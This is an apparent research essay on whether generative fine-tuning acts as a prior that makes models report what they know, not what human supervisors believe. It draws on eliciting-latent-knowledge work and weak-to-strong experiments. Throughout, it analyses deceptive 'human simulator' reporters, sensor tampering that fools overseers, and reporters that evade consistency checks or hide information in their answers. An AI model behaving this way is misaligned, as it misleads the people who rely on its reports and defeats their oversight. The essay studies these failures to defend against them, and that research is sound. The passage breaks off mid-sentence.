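# Generative fine-tuning on task data as a prior for eliciting what a model knows

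## The question and the ideas it rests on

Large language models learn most of what they can do from unlabeled text. Developers then train them on labels, usually from people, to perform a particular task. This works well when those people can tell good answers from bad ones. When they can't check the material a model handles, their mistakes get into the labels. Research on weak-to-strong generalization is mostly experimental and concerns how far a model can outperform the flawed labels it is trained on. Research on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is mostly theoretical and concerns how to train a model to report what it knows, including what no human can verify. Generative fine-tuning, which means training a model on a task's text before training it on labels, comes from the experimental work but may supply something that ELK researchers have been looking for.

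Suppose a company wants a model that flags unsafe code patches, which are small changes to an existing program. Engineers read thousands of patches and mark each one safe or unsafe. The model reads code better than the engineers do, and a few patches contain flaws so subtle that the engineers mark them safe. Training on these labels might produce a model that answers "is this patch safe?" or one that answers "would an engineer think this patch is safe?" The two answers agree on most patches but differ on those that fool the engineers, which are the ones the company most needs to catch.

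*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same case and adds that correct labels would not distinguish the two rules. If the engineers label only patches they fully understand, both rules fit every label and differ only later, on the harder code.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

Experiments on this problem are hard to run because nobody can score the model if nobody can tell which patches are unsafe. In OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) got around this by using a weaker model in place of the human. They fine-tuned a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels. The supervisor then labeled new examples, making some mistakes. They trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. They also trained another copy of the larger model on the correct labels and used its score as the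 ceiling, an estimate of the best the larger model could do on the task. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the student does better than its supervisor.

The idea that this could happen assumes that the supervisor's labels only need to bring out a skill the model already has, not teach it. A model that can write complicated code, for example, presumably has some internal representation of whether code does what it should.

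To measure how much comes out, Burns and colleagues use the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In one of their smaller experiments, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervised a newer network that had learned from images without any labels. AlexNet classified 56.6 percent of the test images correctly and the student 60.7 percent, while the student's ceiling was 63.7 percent. The student gained 4.1 points out of a possible 7.1, a PGR of about 58 percent. A more capable student in the same experiment reached 64.2 percent, but its ceiling was 74.9 percent, so its PGR was only 41.5 percent. PGR reflects how much of a student's own ability the labels brought out, so a more accurate student can have a lower PGR.

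EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiments on open models, points out that a student has a PGR of zero if it copies its supervisor perfectly, including the mistakes. The student therefore succeeds only if it does not fit its training labels perfectly, which is slightly odd for machine learning.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. An AI system operates its locks, sensors and other machinery. The system relies on a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would show next. The system searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

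Some sequences produce a video that shows a diamond even though the real one is gone. The thief might leave a convincing fake on the pedestal, or someone might tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. To predict the tampered video correctly, the predictor has to infer, somewhere in its computation, that the tampering will happen. In this sense, it "knows" the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues don't formally define knowledge. They consider only cases that leave little to dispute, where the question is a plain one about the world, the answer is clearly wrong, and the predictor relied on a fact that contradicts the answer.

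To get at this knowledge, they attach a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor. It shares the predictor's computation and learns to answer questions such as "is the diamond still in the room?" People can supply training answers only for scenes they understand. The hope is that the reporter will also answer honestly about scenes people don't understand.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. If the predictor represents what occupies each point in space, while a person thinks in categories like "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag", the direct translator finds the diamond's coordinates and picks the matching category. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the predicted video, without using the predictor's account of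 the room. If the camera has been tampered with to hide a theft, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is there.

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a forum post, argues that a reporter can be a "human simulator" whatever its motive, although the name may suggest that it wants to please people. The reporter may simply have learned to reason about the scene for itself, much as a human would, and it then fails on hard questions because its own reasoning is too weak. On this reading, ELK asks for a reporter structured to draw its answers from the predictor. Such a reporter, called a direct translator, can still be wrong about the world if the predictor is wrong, but it does not replace the predictor's knowledge with a person's opinion.

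The code model's internal processing of a patch corresponds roughly to the predictor, and the final step that outputs "safe" or "unsafe" to the reporter, although the two are not separate in this model. A direct translator answers whether the patch is safe, as far as the model can tell, while a human simulator answers whether an engineer would think it is safe.

### What the labels can decide

If the labels contain no errors, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers throughout training. They therefore have the same loss, the number that measures how badly a model's answers fit the labels and that training is meant to reduce. Since the labels fit both equally well, only a prior can distinguish them. A prior is whatever makes training favor one solution over another independently of the labels.

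Friedl and colleagues prove a version of this. They consider an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some in situations outside it, and a training method that is indifferent among all agents that perform optimally in training. They show that such a method may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator. The result is less final than the paper's title suggests, because the theorem assumes an indifferent method, and a method with a suitable prior is not indifferent. Solving ELK from correct labels therefore requires some kind of prior to select among the optimal agents.

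If the labels do contain human errors, the human simulator fits them better. Suppose the engineers label 1,000 patches and pass 20 unsafe ones, all with the same kind of hidden flaw. The human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches 980, so the labels are evidence for the wrong solution. Friedl and colleagues prove a stronger result for their idealized agents. When the evaluator's mistakes are learnable, every agent that performs optimally under all conditions is the simulator. If the engineers had instead mislabeled 20 patches through random slips, the mistakes would not be learnable. No rule about what engineers believe would predict which patches they mislabeled, so the human simulator would have no advantage.

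So a prior only has to break a tie when the labels are clean, but it has to outweigh evidence when they contain systematic errors, which is much harder. Christiano and colleagues concentrate on clean labels, partly because they think data errors are the more tractable problem. To handle errors, they suggest, for instance, penalizing an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is better, and rechecking the few labels that most affect what the reporter learns. They also observe that a prior strong enough to select the direct translator from perfect labels would still select it if errors were rare enough. If 10,000 examples suffice to train the honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 should do no harm.

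Weak-to-strong experiments are far from that regime. AlexNet, one of the weak supervisors, was wrong on 43 percent of the test images. Students still beat such supervisors, which suggests that something in the students already makes copying less likely. The limits on training also help. Burns and colleagues expect that with unlimited data, plain training on weak labels would end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero.

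### Priors, salience and generative fine-tuning

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the probability assigned to a hypothesis before seeing the data. Here the term more loosely means anything that makes training favor some solutions over others. A network's architecture can act as a prior, as can training's tendency to find simple functions first or the concepts the model learned in earlier training. Developers can also add a regularizer, a term in the loss that penalizes some solutions more than others. Christiano and colleagues look for their prior mainly among regularizers, such as penalties on a reporter's complexity or running time.

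Burns and colleagues suggest that a student can outdo its supervisor when the model already has the relevant concepts and the task is "salient" to it, meaning, roughly, that training or probing finds the concept readily. They list a good definition of salience among the open problems. One measure they propose is how accurately a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's frozen internal activations, can read off the concept. EleutherAI compares salience to a Bayesian prior. On this view, the data give stronger evidence for the supervisor's crude heuristics than for the truth, but the student starts with a higher prior on the truth.

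Generative fine-tuning is a way to raise salience without labels. Developers first train the model further to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from the task, then train it on the supervisor's labels. For the code model, the text might be patches, the surrounding programs and discussions of the patches, with all "safe" and "unsafe" labels removed. The idea came from earlier work in which a language model trained on online reviews developed a clear internal representation of sentiment without being told which reviews were positive. Burns and colleagues tried this step on the task of predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, and the student recovered more of the gap than without it.

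Generative fine-tuning shifts the prior toward the direct translator only if it makes "is this patch safe?" easier to find relative to "would an engineer think it safe?" It is not obvious that it would, because text about patches contains a good deal of evidence about both which code fails and what engineers believe. If the extra training makes both concepts easier to find by the same amount, the human simulator is as likely to be learned as before. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) list human beliefs among the features that could be more salient to a model than truth, and none of the elicitation methods they tested worked reliably when there were salient distractions.

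The idea that generative fine-tuning acts as a prior for direct translation is an interpretation that joins two mostly separate lines of work. Burns and colleagues mention the human simulator as a way a student can fail, and they offer their setup as a general method for studying problems like ELK, but they explain the gain from generative fine-tuning only by salience. The ELK report predates that result by two years. Among published work, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to linking the two lines. It takes the result as support for the view that a model can correct its teacher's errors if its priors make the intended signal look simpler than the teacher's misreadings. It introduces the direct translator and the human simulator in a separate discussion and does not connect them to this view.

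Recent theory also leaves this gap open. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) prove for a simplified two-layer network that training on a weak model's outputs can draw out a feature that earlier training had only roughly located. However, their weak model is nearly right about the task, so what it believes differs little from the truth.

### Usually right, or right in every plausible case

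The two lines of work also have different standards of success. Burns and colleagues have an average-case aim, which is to find methods that usually help. They report typical results across many datasets and say that none of their methods works in every setting.

ELK aims for a training strategy that works even in the worst case. Christiano and colleagues describe their research as a game in which a "builder" proposes a strategy and a "breaker" describes a situation in which it would produce a bad reporter. One coherent, physically possible situation is enough to defeat the strategy, even if it is unlikely. They use this rule because they fear that a method that works on AI of about human ability could fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 percent.

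A higher PGR after generative fine-tuning is therefore evidence for an average-case claim, but no number of such results could establish the worst-case claim. A theoretical counterexample can refute the worst-case claim without showing how often the failure would occur in practice.

High average accuracy can mislead even someone who is content with the average case. A code model that is right on 99 percent of test patches might be wrong on the 1 percent that fool engineers. If an attacker or another AI system searches for patches that the model will approve, those patches will no longer be rare. The SmartVault does this kind of search itself, because it chooses actions by how good their predicted results look. If its reporter were a human simulator, the search would favor tampering with the camera whenever that could fool a person.

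## Worst-case arguments about penalties that favor direct translation

Clean labels can't separate the direct translator from the human simulator, so an obvious remedy is to train the reporter with a penalty that is higher for the simulator. In the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues try five such penalties and find a counterexample to each. Generative fine-tuning is not one of the five, but the same counterexamples apply to any prior that is supposed to favor direct translation.

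### The builder and the breaker

In each round of the game, the breaker responds to the builder's strategy with a test case, which specifies how the predictor works inside and how people answer the training questions. The builder describes the honest reporter that training ought to produce in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder may still argue that the case is incoherent and ask for more detail. If this fails, the builder needs a new strategy.

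The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* applies the same method to ideas outside the center's ELK report. The builder still has the burden of proof, and a counterexample need only be possible, so some are strange. In one, an AI system commits to its next 50,000 actions and installs a device that cuts power to its motors if it deviates. This defeats a plan to detect hidden tampering by finding similar actions that tamper visibly, because any change to the sequence stops the system.

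Most of the ELK report uses a simpler test case. In this case, the predictor is a Bayes net, a network of variables in which the probability of each depends on a few others. People reason with their own Bayes net, which has variables such as "where the diamond is". The direct translator computes the human variables from the predictor's, while the human simulator infers them from the video and the actions alone. Christiano and colleagues don't expect real models to be this simple, but they think a real model might reason this way about some things, and that a strategy that fails here would be unlikely to work on something more complicated.

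A penalty enters training as an added term:

total loss = loss on the answers + λ × penalty

The number λ sets the penalty's strength. With clean labels, the penalty alone decides between the two reporters.

### Complexity and computation time

A penalty on complexity looks promising because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. A translator that answers a single kind of question needs only a few of those definitions.

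The simulator's complexity depends only on the human model, but the translator's can grow with the predictor. Suppose the question is how many people are in the room. If the predictor represents the room as solid objects, the translation is short. It gets longer if the predictor represents the room as molecules, and longer still if it uses atoms or fields. Eventually the translation may be longer than a complete description of human reasoning.

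Christiano and colleagues make this precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. In their version, people see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. They explain these counts by supposing there are objects that sit still, flicker or travel. The predictor tracks every cell. To find an object in the predictor's account, the direct translator must store the object's full pattern, so the translator's length grows in proportion to the number of cells in the pattern. The simulator stores only rules for how objects behave, and the length of these rules grows more slowly, so the simulator is simpler when the objects are large enough.

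A penalty on computation time rests on a similar intuition. To answer even one question, the simulator has to run inference in the human model, while the translator looks up what the predictor has already computed. But a lookup in a predictor with 10 trillion variables may involve many of them. If inference in the human model takes a fixed amount of time, the translator will be slower than the simulator when the predictor is large enough.

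This counterexample is weaker than the one against penalizing complexity, because inference in the human model may not take a fixed amount of computation. Some inference problems are too hard for anyone to solve exactly, and a simulator that tries to solve them as well as it can may need more and more time. The direct translator can reuse the predictor's work, but this helps only if the training questions include problems that the predictor has solved and that would take the simulator a lot of computation. An encrypted message, for example, doesn't help if neither can decrypt it. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a clever dataset that gives the translator a large enough advantage.

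### Penalizing "downstream" variables

The predictor computes its video last. A human simulator needs that video to determine what a person would see, while a direct translator can instead use the variables that represent the diamond. This suggests penalizing a reporter for relying on variables that come late, or "downstream", in the predictor's computation.

In practice, the reporter chooses which of the predictor's activations to read, and the penalty counts all the computation used to produce them. It must also count the reporter's own computation. Otherwise the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs, with almost no penalty, and recompute everything else itself.

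Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen rips an hour later. The direct translator can answer "the diamond is gone" as soon as the predictor has inferred the theft. The human simulator can give that answer only after the predictor reaches the rip, because only then is it clear that a person will notice. The penalty therefore favors the direct translator, as intended.

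Now take a robber who tampers with the camera first. Suppose the predictor works through the scene in four stages, and each costs 10 units of computation:

1. The robber reaches the camera.
2. The robber alters it so that it will always show the diamond in place, and leaves no clue that a person could find.
3. The robber takes the diamond, having planned to do so only if nobody could detect it.
4. The camera produces the final video, which shows a diamond on the pedestal.

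The direct translator reads up to stage 3 and answers that the diamond is gone, with a penalty of 30. The ordinary human simulator reads the final video and answers that the diamond is there, with a penalty of 40. But a third kind of reporter can stop after stage 2, when it is not yet settled whether the robber will take the diamond but already certain that a person will believe it is safe. This reporter answers that the diamond is there, with a penalty of only 20.

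An honest reporter says "safe" once it finds a good argument that the diamond is safe. The shortcut reporter also accepts a good argument that a person will believe the diamond is safe. With more arguments to choose from, it can often stop searching sooner.

The penalty favors the shortcut only if the shortcut saves time during training, which it can do even though training contains no undetectable thefts. In some ordinary scenes, it may become clear early on that a person will see a safe diamond, while establishing that the diamond really is safe takes much longer. The shortcut gives the right answer faster in these scenes, so training can select it, and it then fails in the case of the robber. The SmartVault's search may even favor tampering in which the appearance of safety is established first, because such tampering gets the reporter to say "safe".

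In code review, too, a model may be able to tell almost at once that an engineer will approve a small patch with a clear comment and passing tests, but need much more work to trace whether some rare input makes the patch write outside its allocated memory. A penalty that rewards early answers would then favor a model that reports whether the engineer will approve.

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new strategies, and several of the 197 entries tried to repair this one. *ELK prize results* groups the entries by the counterexamples that defeat them. Some penalized the number of activations a reporter reads, instead of how late they come. The robber example defeats this too, because settling what a person will believe may take fewer activations than settling what is true. Others restricted the reporter to a small fixed set of activations for each question. But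 a predictor might keep something like a list of sentences about the world, added in whatever order it inferred them, so nobody could know in advance where the diamond would be mentioned. Still others gave many reporters random samples of activations, hoping that some samples would suffice for translation but not for simulation. If simulation needs far fewer activations, nearly every sample that allows translation will also allow simulation.

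### Other predictors and other inputs

The two remaining penalties compare a reporter's behavior across different situations. The direct translator is specific to one predictor. For example, it might decide whether the diamond is present by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would produce nonsense in a predictor that used those variables for something else. A human simulator needs only the video and the actions, so it works with almost any predictor. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest penalizing reporters that work with many predictors.

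A bad reporter can avoid this penalty by memorizing a description of the intended predictor. It checks whether it is attached to that predictor, simulates a human if so, and gives nonsense answers otherwise. Storing the description makes the bad reporter more complex, which would favor the translator if the description were long. But even an enormous predictor can have a short description. A physics simulation, for instance, may apply the same few laws to billions of atoms.

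The last penalty is for answers that are inconsistent across inputs. A person might compare two nearly identical scenes and notice that the reporter mentions tampering only in the one where it is obvious. Christiano and colleagues also give a statistical version. Suppose certain commands corrupt the camera's memory but look harmless to people. Given those commands, the predictor expects tampering with 49 percent probability and a successful defense of the diamond with 1 percent. People would put both at 1 percent, but the diamond appears safe in about half of these scenes.

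The human simulator has to explain each safe-looking video using the human model, in which tampering and a successful defense are equally likely, so it reports each in about 25 percent of scenes. Because either one is enough to explain the video, it reports both in less than 1 percent of scenes, compared with about 6 percent if the two were independent. The direct translator reports them in 49 percent and 1 percent of scenes, with no such relationship between them. A penalty on the suspicious correlation would therefore count against the simulator.

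A bad reporter could respond by looking for correlations that a checker might detect and adjusting its answers to cancel them. This requires information about where human expectations go wrong. The reporter could get that information from a model only twice as large as the human one, even if the predictor is a trillion times as large, so cheating need not get harder as the predictor grows. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight", and they think some consistency check might still give the translator a large advantage.

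### What survived, and the speed prior

Christiano and colleagues ended up more hopeful than this list of failed proposals suggests. They first thought the core of the problem was finding any loss at all that favors the direct translator. By the end, they thought several of their techniques could handle the simplest version of the counterexample, and they were unsure whether a fundamental difficulty remained.

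Much of this hope rested on penalizing computation time, especially in combination with consistency checks. A reporter that had to be consistent across randomly chosen scenes might need to consider a vast number of other scenes before it could safely lie about one, so honesty might take the least computation. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also described a more modest hope. Even if the best-scoring reporter were dishonest, it might use direct translation internally as one step among others, and people with AI assistance might then be able to extract that step and discard the rest. The report rated it plausible, though less than 50 percent likely, that the penalties could be improved enough to make bad reporters typically work this way.

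Penalizing reporters that work with many predictors also seemed promising to them when the reporter is much simpler than the predictor. They were most excited about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. The direct translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's variables are, whereas the simulator searches for a consistent story. They could not yet define this kind of "reason" precisely.

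A speed prior, which favors fast computations, can select a lookup table if the preference for speed is strong enough. The table stores the training answers and is useless on anything new. Weaker speed priors also generalize badly. Suppose a model learns to simulate balls bouncing in a box, and in training each ball hits only its neighbors. A speed prior favors checking only for collisions between neighbors, which fails once the balls mix. The usual remedy is to penalize complexity as well, but then the breaker can again make the direct translator so complex that its speed advantage doesn't compensate.

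The balance between the two penalties therefore matters. The later review *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* considers the argument that a reporter should always prefer to reuse the predictor's work. It counters that the prior favors whichever reporter gets the best loss for its computation, relative to its complexity, and that without careful balancing this could be the human simulator. A speed prior may well help in practice, since reusing finished work does save computation, but nobody has shown how to set it so that this saving is always enough to favor direct translation.

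Penalties on the reporter also cannot help when the predictor contains nothing for a direct translator to translate. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers such a case, in which the predictor, in some sense, does not know whether it is predicting smiling people or tampered sensors. The paper calls this situation extremely weird, and one might not count it as a failure of ELK at all.

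### Changing the predictor instead

Generative fine-tuning changes the predictor, and so changes which facts a reporter can easily read, without adding a penalty to the reporter. Before this step, the facts that make a patch unsafe might be scattered across a code model's activations, and a reporter would need a long computation to assemble them. After more training on patches and the programs around them, a simple function of the activations might be enough. That would make the direct translator simpler and faster, without any change to the penalties on complexity and time. It would also weaken the counterexamples to those penalties, which depend on direct translation being complex or slow.

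The ELK report allows a solution to change how the model is trained, provided that training uses a similar amount of computation and the finished model runs about as fast and predicts about as well as it would have otherwise. A short additional stage of next-token training should meet these conditions if it does not worsen the model's predictions on other data.

The conditions are harder to meet if the developer forces the predictor to use human concepts, for instance by rewarding it for having neurons that correspond to diamonds, robbers and sensors. The most efficient way to predict the world may not use these concepts. A developer who required them might then end up with a weaker model than a less careful competitor, and the conditions are meant to prevent this.

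Some contest entries sent only part of the predictor's computation through human concepts. In one family of entries, the predictor runs for a while, translates its state into the human model, has another AI system reason within that model, and translates the result back. An honest translation would let the predictor use the other system's work, while a simulated human opinion would add no new information. The Alignment Research Center replied that there may be better ways to use the other system. The predictor could describe an imaginary room where a computer in the corner is running whatever calculation the predictor needs, and the computer's output will determine what happens next. The other system would then do that calculation. This would help the predictor, but the human model would contain almost nothing about the real room.

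Another family of proposals rewarded the reporter when its answers helped a second AI system with some task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. The reporter could hide information in its phrasing. If the rules prevented that, it could hide information in its answers about things people can't check, such as events on the far side of the moon. Questions about the moon are easy to exclude, but whenever tampering is possible, the video will leave many facts uncertain, including whether tampering took place.

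Some entries proposed compressing the predictor's state, keeping what was needed to answer questions and discarding what would reveal a person's beliefs. The center's counterexample is a compressor that simulates the human first and stores only the resulting opinions. This could be the most compact summary possible because it omits everything that is meaningless to people. The center was unsure whether such a compressor could run in a reasonable time, and it acknowledged that the proposal makes a bad reporter's task harder.

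The family closest to generative fine-tuning trains a series of gradually stronger predictors, each with its own reporter, and penalizes only the change from one reporter to the next. For a very simple predictor, direct translation may be the easiest way to answer. If each later predictor differs only slightly, updating the translator should be easier than replacing it with a simulator. Machine-learning researchers commonly hold a similar view, that a model trained to be honest early on will tend to stay honest. The center replies that a predictor can change gradually and still acquire a completely new way of representing the world, which at first contributes only a little to its predictions. The translator then needs a new dictionary for that part, and adding a human simulator there may be easier.

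That objection also applies to generative fine-tuning if the extra text teaches the model a new way to represent the task. The objections about hidden messages and imaginary computers mostly don't, because they concern reporters or predictors that find an easier way to earn a reward meant for honest translation. Generative fine-tuning has no such reward, since it only trains the model to predict text. For the same reason, it doesn't specifically favor translation, and its effect depends on what helps predict the text. For example, predicting crash reports largely requires knowing what the code does, whereas review comments depend largely on what engineers think it does.

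The extra training may also reduce the penalty on the human simulator. In the main counterexamples of the ELK report, the simulator has to build its own model of people, but Christiano and colleagues note that a real reporter could reuse the predictor's. They think this is almost inevitable if the two are trained together. A language model has learned to predict what people write, so it already contains much that a simulator could reuse. They also warn against making the reporter quick to learn by letting it share parameters with the predictor, since this could itself favor imitating humans. The warning applies to generative fine-tuning, which is meant to make a task quick to learn from what the model already represents.

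The outcome therefore depends on the difference between the two reporters' penalties. Suppose that before generative fine-tuning, the direct translator's penalty is 100 and the human simulator's is 80, on whatever combination of complexity and time training penalizes. If the extra step lowers these to 60 and 40, the translator's penalty is still 20 higher, so training still favors the simulator. If it lowers the translator's penalty to 60 and leaves the simulator's at 80, training favors the translator. With clean labels, a prior solves the problem only if direct translation has a lower penalty than every dishonest reporter that fits the labels just as well, including the one that stops early in the robber's case. The worst-case standard requires this for every predictor that could plausibly arise and that knows the answer, even one in which human belief is as easy to read as the truth.

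## How a prior and weak labels combine mathematically

If labels contain errors that a simulator can learn, a prior that favors direct translation must be strong enough to outweigh them. EleutherAI likens salience to a prior. Bayes' rule expresses this comparison as a sum, from which we can calculate how many labels a prior of a given strength can outweigh.

### The prior, the labels and the odds

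Take two hypotheses about the labels on code patches. Under T, for truth, a label tells whether the patch is safe, apart from random mistakes. Under S, for simulation, it tells whether the supervisor thinks the patch is safe. A student that settles on T answers as the direct translator would, and one that settles on S answers as the human simulator would. After n labels,

log [P(T | labels) / P(S | labels)] = log [P(T) / P(S)] + Σ log [P(yᵢ | xᵢ, T) / P(yᵢ | xᵢ, S)]

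where xᵢ is a patch and yᵢ is its label. The left side is the posterior log-odds, which is positive when T is the more probable hypothesis. The first term on the right is the prior log-odds, the lead that T had before the student saw any labels. This is where salience enters. The sum is the data term. Each label adds the logarithm of a ratio, the probability that T gave this label divided by the probability that S gave it. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, split the log-odds in the same way and found that the sum closely predicts how language models respond as a prompt fills with examples.

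Suppose the supervisor is right 80 percent of the time. Under T its errors are noise, so T gives probability 0.8 to the correct label and 0.2 to the wrong one. T's average score is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50 nats a label.

If S gives each observed label a probability of 0.99, it scores ln 0.99, or about −0.01 nats, per label. S therefore gains 0.49 nats on T with each label, and about 102 labels offset a 50-nat prior in favor of T.

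Most of this loss comes from the supervisor's mistakes. Each mistake lowers the log odds of T over S by about 1.6 nats. Each correct label also lowers them, by 0.21 nats, because T assigns some probability to a mistake on every label. The odds switch abruptly from favoring T to favoring S. On average, they still favor T by more than 130 to 1 after 92 labels, but favor S by more than 130 to 1 after 112.

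A lead of 50 nats means odds of about 5 × 10²¹ to 1. Under a prior that halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit in its description, T has this lead if S takes just 72 more bits, or nine bytes, to describe. If S took a million more bits, T's lead would last for about 1.4 million labels. S might well take a million extra bits to describe for a student that had to build a model of people from nothing, but a student that already contains such a model only has to specify how to use it.

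The data term also depends on how well S predicts the supervisor's labels. If S matches only 82 percent of them, it gains 0.029 nats per label, and the same prior outweighs the data until there are about 1,700 labels.

| How well S predicts the labels | Gain of S over T, in nats a label | Labels needed to use up 50 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Matches 80 percent | 0 | No number is enough |
| Matches 82 percent | 0.029 | About 1,700 |
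| Matches 90 percent | 0.175 | About 285 |
| Matches 95 percent | 0.302 | About 166 |
| Gives every label probability 0.99 | 0.490 | About 102 |

Random slips leave S in the first row, since no simulator can learn them.

With error-free labels, the data term is zero and the prior alone determines the result. This assumes that T includes a correct estimate of the error rate. If T still used an error rate of 20 percent, its log-likelihood would be 0.21 nats per label lower than that of a simulator of a perfect supervisor. The prior also need not favor the truth. EleutherAI suggests that a student repeatedly retrained on its own answers might end up with whatever function is most salient to it, even one unrelated to the task.

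### Where gradient descent departs from Bayes' rule

Unlike a Bayesian learner, which compares all its hypotheses from the start, gradient descent changes a single network in small steps, beginning from the pretrained weights. A simulator that would fit the labels better has no influence until a step moves the network toward it.

The two can still agree fairly well. Mingard (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, trained networks by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights on small batches of examples. It compared the resulting functions with those found by drawing weights at random and keeping the draws that fit the training set, which gives the Bayesian posterior. The posterior was the main factor in which functions training found, and settings such as batch size and learning rate made smaller differences. However, the prior in that comparison came from random weights. A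 student in weak-to-strong training starts from weights that already encode a great deal, so the functions near those weights matter more than the ones a random draw would produce.

Bayes' rule also uses each label only once, whereas developers often train on the same labels several times, and each pass can move the student further toward the supervisor. They may also stop training before the student has fitted the labels, which leaves some of the evidence unused. The figure of 102 labels therefore illustrates how the terms trade off, but does not predict what would happen in a real training run.

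Regularizers depart from the formula above in a way that can help T. Developers usually average the loss over the labels and add a penalty of fixed strength. The formula sums the loss instead, so the equivalent penalty in the formula grows in proportion to the number of labels. In the example, a penalty that favored T by more than 0.49 nats per label would keep T ahead however many labels there were. Pretraining and generative fine-tuning add no such penalty, because they affect only where training on the labels starts.

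Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, give the closest evidence that training can behave like a comparison of posterior odds. They trained small transformers on sequences generated from a fixed set of tasks. A network could memorize the set, which fitted the training data best, or learn the general distribution that the tasks came from. With a moderate number of tasks, the networks first behaved as if they had learned the general distribution and later switched to memorizing. Wurgaft and colleagues predict when this happens with a formula that favors solutions that fit the data well and penalizes complex ones. The time before the switch grew faster than the number of tasks.

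Weak labels should produce a similar sequence if the truth is the simpler solution for the student but simulating the supervisor fits the labels better. The student would do better than its supervisor for a while and then begin to copy it. A supervisor with many unrelated misconceptions would take longer to copy than one with a few simple ones. If simulating the supervisor is as simple as the truth, there is no reason to expect the student to do better at first.

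### Limiting what the labels can prove

If S starts with some probability and predicts the labels better than T, enough labels will overcome any finite lead T has in the prior. A student can avoid this only if it has no good hypothesis about its supervisor, and a large student might lack one despite having far more hypotheses than the supervisor. For example, a supervisor might read nine patches in ten carefully and guess on the tenth. The student may have concepts of a careful reviewer and a careless one, but not of a reviewer who is careless one time in ten. The careful reviewer is then the best fit available, and the student treats the labels that don't fit as errors. This protection weakens as the gap between student and supervisor grows, because a more capable student is more likely to have the missing concept.

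A proposed remedy treats weak labels as "virtual evidence". An ordinary Bayesian update on a statement sets its probability to one and rules out everything that contradicts it, which is too strong a response to labels that are partly wrong. A virtual-evidence update only multiplies the statement's odds by some factor, such as two. If every label had the same factor, the model would still end up imitating the weak labels, only later. The remedy therefore also bounds the labels' combined effect by making later labels count for less and less.

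If the labels have weights 1, 0.99, 0.99² and so on, the weights add up to 100. S can then gain at most 49 nats, however many labels arrive, and T keeps about one nat of its 50-nat lead. Weights that shrink more slowly may not preserve that lead. The series 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on has no finite sum, so with those weights S would eventually overtake T, although only after some 10⁴⁴ labels.

The bound has a drawback, because the student must also learn from the labels which task its developers want. A third hypothesis might be that a label depends on whether the patch has a comment. If comments are unrelated to the actual labels, this hypothesis can do no better than give each label a probability of one half, for a score of −0.69. T gains 0.19 nats per label over it, or at most 19 nats in total under the same weights. If the comment hypothesis started 20 nats ahead of T, the student would never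 learn the right task. The total weight has to be large enough for the student to identify the task but small enough that it doesn't learn the simulator, and there may be no such value.

Statisticians have a worked-out version of bounded evidence. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, were concerned with models that are slightly wrong about their data, and don't discuss AI supervisors. Their method conditions on the observed data being close to what a hypothesis would produce, without requiring an exact match. In practice, this is roughly the same as replacing the number of observations n with

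1 / (1/n + 1/α)

which can never exceed α. In their example, a fair coin appears to land heads 51 percent of the time because of recording errors. An analyst who expects distortions of about two percentage points sets α at 1,250, so a million tosses count as about 1,248. The standard analysis eventually rejects the fair coin, while the adjusted one continues to favor it. If heads come up 56 percent of the time, the adjusted analysis turns against the fair coin too.

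The user has to choose α from a rough idea of how corrupted the data are, but people who can't check the hardest patches don't know this for those patches, which matter most. A cap also can't give T a lead it didn't already have. If T and S start level, S moves ahead with the first few labels and stays there.

### Students that would have to contradict themselves

Several theorems give conditions under which a student does better than its supervisor. Their relevance to ELK depends largely on whether the student could also have learned a good model of the supervisor.

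*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) proves that a student can correct its supervisor if copying the supervisor's mistakes would make it commit others. Each example has a set of neighbors, which might be paraphrases of a sentence or, for code, the same patch with different variable names. A student is robust at an example if it gives the example and all its neighbors the same answer. When a mislabeled example has correctly labeled neighbors, a robust student can't match both its label and theirs.

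The theorem measures these connections with a number c, called expansion. Take any large enough set of correctly labeled examples. Its neighbors must include a share of the mislabeled examples that is more than c times the set's own share of the correctly labeled ones. For a student that is robust everywhere, and for examples of one true class,

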